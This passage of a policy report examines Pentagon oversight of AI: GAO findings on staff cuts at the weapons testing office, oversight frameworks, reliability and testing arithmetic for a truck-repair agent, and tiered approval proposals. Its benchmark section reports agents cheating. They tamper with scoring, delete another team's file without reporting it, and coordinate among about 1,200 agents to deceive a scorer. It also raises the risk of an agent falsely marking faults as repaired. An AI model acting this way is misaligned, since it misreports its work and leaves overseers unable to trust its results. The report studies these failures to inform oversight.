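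Companies offered to license targeting software for the Army's new infantry vehicle for around $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year in total. The Army refused and began looking for cheaper terms. Another service that receives a similar offer would bargain better if it knew the Army had refused.

The DoD agreed to start collecting lessons. According to FEDweek, it had also agreed with an earlier GAO recommendation to write department-wide guidance on buying AI.

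### Which employees work on AI?

The DoD could fill oversight jobs more easily if it knew who had the skills. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that the department could not fully identify its AI workforce or the positions that required AI skills. It had defined AI work roles but had not assigned anyone to complete the remaining steps, such as labeling those roles in personnel databases.

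In August 2024, the DoD said it would label the roles by September 2026 and finish defining the workforce by March 2027, but said it needed more money. GAO had received no further information by September 2025.

The DoD cut more than 78,000 civilian jobs in 2025, about a tenth of its civilian workforce. GAO's *Civilian Workforce* (2026) found that the department did not consistently analyze the effects of the cuts. Without complete labels, the DoD would have trouble telling how many of those who left could test a model or supervise an agent. They may have included both people whose jobs AI can now do and the people best able to notice when it does those jobs badly.

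### Fewer people to oversee weapons tests

One of the cuts was to testing. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to judge independently whether weapons work in realistic conditions. In December 2024 the office issued a manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems, the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024). Five months later, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilian positions.

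The office had been authorized to have 126 civilian positions, of which 106 were filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the number had recovered to 45 by January 2026. The office's oversight list also shrank, from 265 programs in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. The office went from about two programs per authorized civilian position to almost six, and then to just under four. These ratios are only a rough guide to workload because they leave out military staff and include administrators.

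Staff told GAO they had been given more programs, programs in unfamiliar fields, or both. They had particular gaps in electronic warfare, which includes jamming and false signals. An enemy could use those methods to fool a model that performed well in tests without them. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reported that the office also lost its directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, although it gained new units for cyber and space.

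The office may not be overseeing much of the newest equipment. By February 2026 it oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 programs on a fast-track purchasing route called the middle tier of acquisition. Some staff worried that the services could use the fast track to avoid certain tests.

Hegseth justified the reorganization by saying that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions, and estimated savings of $300 million a year. In a November 2025 speech, he described a broader policy: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." In other words, the DoD would accept more flawed purchases to reduce the chance that troops go into battle without equipment they need. This is a reasonable trade if the flaws are found while engineers can still fix them, but if nobody tests for a flaw, the risk passes to the troops who use the weapon.

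Some of the 92 programs dropped from the list had finished testing, and the DoD had canceled or merged others, so the smaller list does not mean that 92 programs lost oversight they needed. Other organizations also test weapons, including one that reports to the under secretary for research and engineering. Its web page, *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, acknowledges that the tools and methods for assessing AI are "still emerging."

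Outsiders have also lost a way to follow the results. In an August 2026 letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), members of Congress complained that the DoD had removed all of the testing office's unclassified annual reports from its website. The testing office had also missed a deadline for telling Congress how the reorganization affected its work.

GAO concluded that the cuts increase the risk of troops receiving weapons with "undocumented" shortfalls. Military Times pointed out that GAO did not confirm a case in which a weapon reached troops with an undetected problem. But undocumented faults are hard to count, so the lack of a known case is weak evidence that the cuts were safe.

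Documenting a fault also does not prevent harm on its own. Testers had found the Patriot fault that later contributed to the Tornado shootdown. More testers would not have saved the crew unless the Army had acted on the results, but without the test, the Army would have had no warning to pass on.

The DoD could find out whether the cuts are doing harm by comparing the serious faults that appear after fielding in two groups of similar programs: those the office still oversees and those it no longer oversees. The office probably kept the riskier programs, so the comparison would have to account for that difference. It would also depend on units reporting faults to a central database.

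## Proposed oversight and reliability requirements

Researchers, auditors and military staff have proposed requirements that could fill some of the gaps GAO found in the DoD's oversight of AI.

Suppose an Army office wants an AI agent to handle the paperwork for a broken truck. The agent would take 20 steps, from reading the crew's fault report to ordering the part and preparing the release form, and a supervisor would check the file at the end. The proposals would help an official decide which steps to give the agent and who should oversee it. None of them sets a maximum failure rate, so the official would have to work one out.

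### Automate task routing before analysis

*Automating the Action Officer* (Canter, 2026) divides staff work into five stages: a request arrives, someone assigns it, an officer analyzes the problem, the officer writes a paper or briefing, and someone follows up.

Canter, a civilian planner at the Pentagon, thinks software will consistently beat people at assigning tasks, because it can search organization charts and regulations for the responsible office. One task reached Canter weeks late after sitting in several wrong offices. Canter considers analysis the riskiest stage to automate, because officers who hand it over may stop thinking critically and be unable to explain their conclusions. Canter proposes that officers frame the question themselves before using AI to break it into parts.

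This is one official's experience and includes no error rates, but the order makes sense. An office that receives the wrong task will usually send it back, so an official can see and count routing mistakes, while a weak analysis may never be sent back. Parasuraman and colleagues were willing to automate analysis to a high level, but they meant processing information, whereas Canter's "analysis" includes deciding what question to answer.

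An official who followed Canter would first let the agent send fault reports to the right repair shop and leave the diagnosis to the mechanic. The official should also check that the next stage can keep up. If the agent delivers 200 reports a day to a shop that can diagnose 50, the trucks will wait for diagnosis instead of routing.

### Four conditions for the person who checks

Human review is the usual safeguard for the remaining steps. According to Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Sterz and colleagues argued in 2024 that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold:

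| Condition | Meaning | A question about the truck agent |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The overseer can step in to reduce a risk | Can the supervisor cancel an order the agent has placed? |
| Epistemic access | The overseer knows enough to recognize the risk and deal with it | Can the supervisor see which model year the agent looked up? |
| Self-control | The overseer is in charge of their own actions, and not exhausted or drunk, for example | How many files does the supervisor check at the end of a long shift? |
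| Fitting intentions | The overseer wants to do the job properly | Do commanders reward careful checks, or only fast repairs? |

Because all four are necessary, an official cannot make up for a missing one by strengthening another. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had causal power but little epistemic access, so giving the crew more power to abort the engagement would not have helped.

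The conditions are harder to apply than they seem because most are matters of degree. For example, a supervisor may be slightly tired but know the software fairly well. The official still needs to know how many errors that supervisor would catch, which requires a trial with planted errors.

Faas and colleagues studied how people experience overseeing AI. In four workshops, psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI model's grades for 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every grade, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred other approaches, such as learning where the AI was weak and looking for mistakes there, or concentrating on borderline cases.

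The workshops were small, and Faas and colleagues studied people's needs, not how many errors they caught. But the frustration matters for the fourth condition, since someone who finds the checking pointless may stop doing it properly. Before relying on a supervisor, an official should divide the time available by the number of files and ask whether anyone could check a file in that time.

### Putting the oversight plan on paper

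*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework for planning oversight. The framework grew out of a seminar of researchers from computer science, psychology, law and other fields. It defines oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce its risks. An organization therefore has to assign the job to someone and train them for it.

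The framework separates the task from its oversight. For the truck, the task layer would include the agent, the clerks and mechanics who use it, and the shop's rules. The oversight layer would include the people and tools that watch over the task, and Gaube and colleagues would usually split it further:

- **Real-time oversight:** the supervisor spots a wrong part number and cancels the order.
- **Systemic oversight:** an engineer studies three months of orders, finds that the agent keeps confusing two model years, and corrects it.
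- **Compliance oversight:** an inspector checks the shop's use of the agent against Army rules and can demand changes.

An official who plans only for real-time oversight will miss problems that can't be seen in any single file. For example, a supervisor who sees one wrong model year a week may correct it each time without realizing that other shops have the same problem.

Gaube and colleagues also say that overseers must receive the relevant information in time, notice it and interpret it correctly. Overseers then need the authority and skill to act, and a feasible action to take. An official can record all this in a template with entries for who monitors which signals, how often, when they should intervene and whom they should tell.

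This would fill the gap that Lugo and Davis found in the DoD's software acquisition procedure, which doesn't require a document setting out how people will oversee a system. It would also give the official a simple reason to stop if nobody can name the person who may switch off the agent, because the office is then not ready to use it.

Gaube and colleagues tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, writing down the roles revealed a risk that neither of two overseers would take responsibility. These trials tested whether the template was practical, but did not measure whether it reduced harm, which is the framework's own standard for effective oversight. An office could also write "supervisor reviews" in every box. Having the supervisor try to stop the agent during a drill would be a better test.

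GAO's broader accountability framework for federal agencies, which Harris (2025) summarized for Congress in *Veterans Affairs*, contains 31 practices under four headings: governance, data, performance and monitoring. Before deploying the truck agent, an official following the framework would define the agent's goals, document its data sources, choose performance measures and arrange to keep checking it in use.

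GAO's performance practices separate tests of each component from tests of the whole system. The truck agent might read fault reports almost perfectly and still order parts the shop already owns, because the inventory is out of date. Bad part records similarly weakened the F-35's logistics system. An official following GAO's practices on data dependencies would look for this problem, but could follow all 31 of GAO's practices and still not know whether a 5 percent failure rate is acceptable.

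### Twenty steps at 99 percent

That depends on how many errors get past review and how much harm they do. Suppose the agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time, and a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another. About 82 percent of 20-step runs (0.99^20) would then have no errors.

The other 18 percent contain at least one error. If the supervisor catches 70 percent of the faulty runs, about 5.5 percent of all runs still get through with an error.

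People make mistakes too. Suppose that clerks who do the paperwork by hand let errors through in 3 percent of runs. The agent then adds about 2.5 undetected errors per 100 runs. If it saves $150 a run, it pays only where an undetected error costs less than about $6,100, which is $150 divided by 0.0246. More generally, the break-even cost is

*C* = *S* / [(1 − *p*ⁿ)(1 − *r*) − *h*]

where *S* is the saving per run, *p* the reliability of each step, *n* the number of steps, *r* the share of faulty runs that review catches, and *h* the share of runs in which people working alone let an error pass. The saving must already include the cost of building the agent, paying the supervisor and redoing rejected runs. The formula also assumes that the agent's errors cost as much as people's.

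All these inputs are assumptions, and the result is sensitive to the first:

| Reliability of each step | Runs without an error | Runs with an undetected error | The agent pays if such an error costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 67% | 10.0% | $2,150 |
| 99% | 82% | 5.5% | $6,100 |
| 99.5% | 90% | 2.9% | Any amount |
| 99.9% | 98% | 0.6% | Any amount |

In the last two rows, the agent and supervisor together let through fewer errors than the clerks do, so the agent is worth using however much an error costs. Even without better software, an agent with 99 percent reliability would match the clerks if the supervisor caught 84 percent of the faulty runs, or if the office gave it only ten of the 20 steps.

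Experiments on automation bias suggest that better software may also make the supervisor less careful. If each step's reliability rose to 99.5 percent but the supervisor caught only 40 percent of the faulty runs, errors would get through in 5.7 percent of runs, slightly more than before. After improving the agent, an official therefore has to measure again what share of faulty runs the supervisor catches.

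Ordering the wrong brake part might cost a few hundred dollars, well under the $6,100 limit, but releasing a truck with faulty brakes could cost far more than that limit. The official could therefore let the agent order parts but still require a mechanic to inspect the truck before release. The formula is least useful for errors that kill people. For those, the DoD would have to set a maximum failure rate that applies regardless of savings.

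### Three thousand trials without a failure

The official also needs evidence that the agent is as reliable as its developer claims. Suppose the DoD wants 95 percent confidence that fewer than one run in 1,000 fails. If the true rate were exactly one in 1,000, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials would be 0.999ⁿ. That chance drops to 5 percent after about 3,000 trials, so seeing no failures in that many trials would be good evidence that the rate is lower.

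A stricter reliability standard requires proportionally more trials. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 10 takes about 30 trials without a failure, one in 100 takes about 300, and one in 10,000 takes about 30,000. If an expert needs ten minutes to judge each trial, 30 trials take five hours and 3,000 take 500 hours.

A strict test will also reject some good systems. An agent that fails once in 3,000 runs fails a third as often as the DoD allows, but it has only a 37 percent chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. The DoD could instead allow one failure and run about 4,700 trials. Testers would have to choose that rule in advance, because otherwise they might keep adding trials until the result looks good.

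### Shared errors and monthly updates

Some violations of the independence assumption do little harm. If each step still goes wrong in 1 percent of runs but the mistakes tend to fall in the same runs, fewer runs contain an error. In the extreme case, all 20 steps fail together and 99 percent of runs are clean. If no run has more than one mistake, 80 percent are clean. The 82 percent figure is therefore close to the worst case for steps with a 1 percent error rate.

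Shared errors are more dangerous when they affect many runs at once. If errors are independent, an office that processes 1,000 runs a month would let through a fairly steady 55 or so faulty ones. If most errors come from a common cause, such as a changed inventory form, the office might have almost none for months and then hundreds in a week. Although the average could be the same, a brigade can cope with a few wrong parts much more easily than with hundreds of trucks waiting for brakes.

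Failures that share a cause also make testing less informative. Suppose testers reach 3,000 trials by running 100 different truck faults 30 times each. If the agent always gets a given fault right or always gets it wrong, they learn no more than they would from 100 trials. Passing every trial would then show only that the failure rate is below about 3 percent. Random trials are also weak evidence of how the agent would perform against an enemy, who could look for an input that makes it fail and use that input repeatedly.

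A second check helps only if it catches errors that the first one misses. Two independent reviewers who each catch 70 percent of faulty runs would together let errors through in 1.6 percent of all runs. If both reviewers miss the same errors, the figure stays at 5.5 percent, the same as with one reviewer.

Frequent updates make this evidence outdated. The DoD wants to be able to deploy new models within 30 days of their release. If it updated the truck agent's model every month and treated each version as new, testers would need 3,000 clean trials per version, or 36,000 a year. At ten minutes each, judging them would take 6,000 hours a year, about the work of three full-time employees. Collecting the evidence from ordinary use would be cheaper but too slow. An office with 300 runs a month would need ten months to reach 3,000, and the agent would have used ten different models by then.

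Testers could automatically rerun a fixed set of old cases after each update, which would catch many new faults with little effort. But developers may adjust the agent until it passes those particular cases, so testers also need cases that developers haven't seen. Where errors would have serious consequences, the office could keep an older model in service until testers finish checking the new one.

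### How reliable were models in late 2026?

Two sets of measurements from late 2026 give some idea of current reliability. The DoD may use different versions or settings, so these results cannot replace its own tests.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a study by Google researchers, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants, and each model tried every question six times. From the results, Kelly and colleagues estimated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it tried each question in a group four times.

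The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the company Gray Swan, gives the share of runs in which an AI agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) writes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that cheating includes tampering with the scoring, crossing a boundary, or reaching a goal in a way that undermines its purpose. In one case, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using and finished the task without reporting the deletion.

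| Model | Developer | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries | Agent runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 97.8% | 92.4% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 96.8% | 85.8% | 8.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 93.4% | 73.7% | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 91.2% | 63.0% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 87.1% | 56.8% | 62.8% |

A small gap between two models on a single try can become a large one when they have to be right every time. Claude Opus 5.5 scored less than 7 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries, but 29 points behind when a model had to be right on all 16 tries. An official who compared only single-try scores might think the two were nearly interchangeable.

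GPT-6.2 Astra tended to repeat its errors when it tried the same question again. If every try were independent, a model with its single-try score would get all 16 right in only about 70 percent of groups. Astra did much better because its mistakes were concentrated on a few questions that it nearly always got wrong. Across the 12 best models, though, failing one question only weakly predicted failing its near-copies. Testers therefore learn more from changing a case slightly than from running it again. A sergeant who previews an agent on one set of training notes learns little about how it will handle the next set.

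Different models often failed the same version of a question. On one spatial question, 15 of the 18 models made mistakes on the same version but few on the other three. Using one company's model to check another's may therefore catch fewer errors than an official would expect.

People may be a more independent check, at least on some tasks. Humans did best on questions about images and worst on mathematical and procedural ones, while the models showed the opposite pattern. About 73 percent of the models' wrong answers were errors of visual perception. A person may therefore be a good check on an agent's reading of a photograph, while software might be better at checking its calculations. However, the military's specialized image-recognition models could have different weaknesses.

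Putting these scores into the 20-step calculation would be a mistake. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so the questions are harder for AI than most office work. The models also had no access to tools such as a search engine or calculator. Individual people made mistakes too, answering the original question in each group correctly 91 percent of the time, even though the researchers had removed the questions that people found hardest.

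A model's reliability depends on its settings as well as its version. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of another Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, from high to low, its score on all 16 tries fell from 80.5 to 63.1 percent. The DoD is short of computing power and may be tempted by settings that use less of it. It should test models at the settings its staff will use.

The cheating figures are less precise. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2 to 7.8 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. Gray Swan pays for its own public tests, though it also sells private ones to AI developers. But the gap between the best and worst models is far too large to be due to chance, and cheating rates don't simply follow accuracy. Gemini 4 Neon was more consistent than either Claude model but cheated about twice as often.

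Cheating is a particular problem for reliability requirements because it can make a failed run look successful. If an office judges the truck agent by how many trucks it clears, the agent might clear one by marking an unrepaired fault as corrected. The file would then look complete, so the supervisor's 70 percent catch rate may not apply. An official should therefore judge the agent on evidence it cannot edit, such as a mechanic's inspection of the truck.

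Agents can also coordinate their cheating. Faisal reports that in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to work in isolation during a cybersecurity test but exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. Counting their results as 1,200 independent trials would have been badly misleading.

### Would thresholds slow adoption?

Supporters of faster adoption can object that formal thresholds would delay it by months and push staff toward unapproved tools, such as public chatbots, whose errors the DoD could not track. Using such tools could be worse than using an approved agent with mediocre reliability.

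The worry about delay is well founded. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a paper for the Naval Postgraduate School, reports that an Authorization to Operate routinely takes three to six months or longer in the Army, Navy and Air Force. It is less clear how many people would switch to unapproved tools, since they could keep using the chatbot on GenAI.mil while the DoD tested agents that act on their own or that many people share.

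The same break-even calculation determines whether a delay does harm. Suppose the truck agent would handle 1,000 runs a month. If an undetected error costs $1,000, the agent saves about $125 a run, so a 15-day review would forgo about $63,000 in savings. If an error costs $10,000, the agent loses about $96 a run, and the same review would avoid a loss of about $48,000. A single rule would therefore be either too slow when errors cost $1,000 or too lax when they cost $10,000.

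Courtney, a Navy lieutenant, proposes matching the review to the risk. A joint board led by the head of the CDAO would run three tiers:

| Tier | Examples | Review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chatbots, document summaries, administrative automation | Automated security scans and performance benchmarks within 72 hours |
| 2 | Predictive maintenance, logistics, aids for intelligence analysis | A 15-day review that builds on another service's certification |
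| 3 | Targeting, autonomous weapons, combat systems | A full assurance case, meaning a structured argument from test evidence that the system is trustworthy enough for a specific use |

An official would place the system in a tier, then collect the evidence required for that tier. This could speed up some adoption. Currently, if the Air Force certifies a model that predicts engine failures and the Navy wants to adapt it for ship turbines, Navy testers don't have to give the Air Force's evidence any weight and may start from scratch. Courtney also argues that operators may reject an insufficiently tested system because they have no reason to trust it.

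The proposal does not say how many trials each tier needs. Courtney identifies this as a wider problem, since each service's testers set their own standards for sample sizes and statistical methods. The DoD could set a number of trials for each tier. An employee could test a drafting agent on 30 past cases in a day, and six people working on nothing else could judge 3,000 trials within a 15-day review. The DoD would still have to decide how often each kind of system may fail.

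Tiers also create an incentive to describe a project as low-risk. The DoD could discourage this by auditing a sample of Tier 1 approvals. It would also need to count how many times a developer submits the same system for reliability testing. A system that fails on average once in 1,000 runs has a 5 percent chance of passing a 3,000-trial test, but about a 40 percent chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

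The board could become a bottleneck. Courtney would return certification to the services if the board missed its published deadlines during its first 18 months. That would press the board to decide quickly, but it could also encourage approvals based on weak evidence. Courtney does not estimate what the board would cost.

A more basic problem is that Courtney's examples sort systems mostly by type, while the harm depends on how people use them. A chatbot falls into Tier 1 even if an officer uses it to write the risk assessment for a rifle range. Predictive maintenance falls into Tier 2 whether the part is a starter motor or a helicopter gearbox. The truck agent would need more than one standard. Sending a fault report to the right shop could be approved in 72 hours, but preparing the form that releases a truck with repaired brakes would need much stronger evidence, or a mechanic's inspection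 first.
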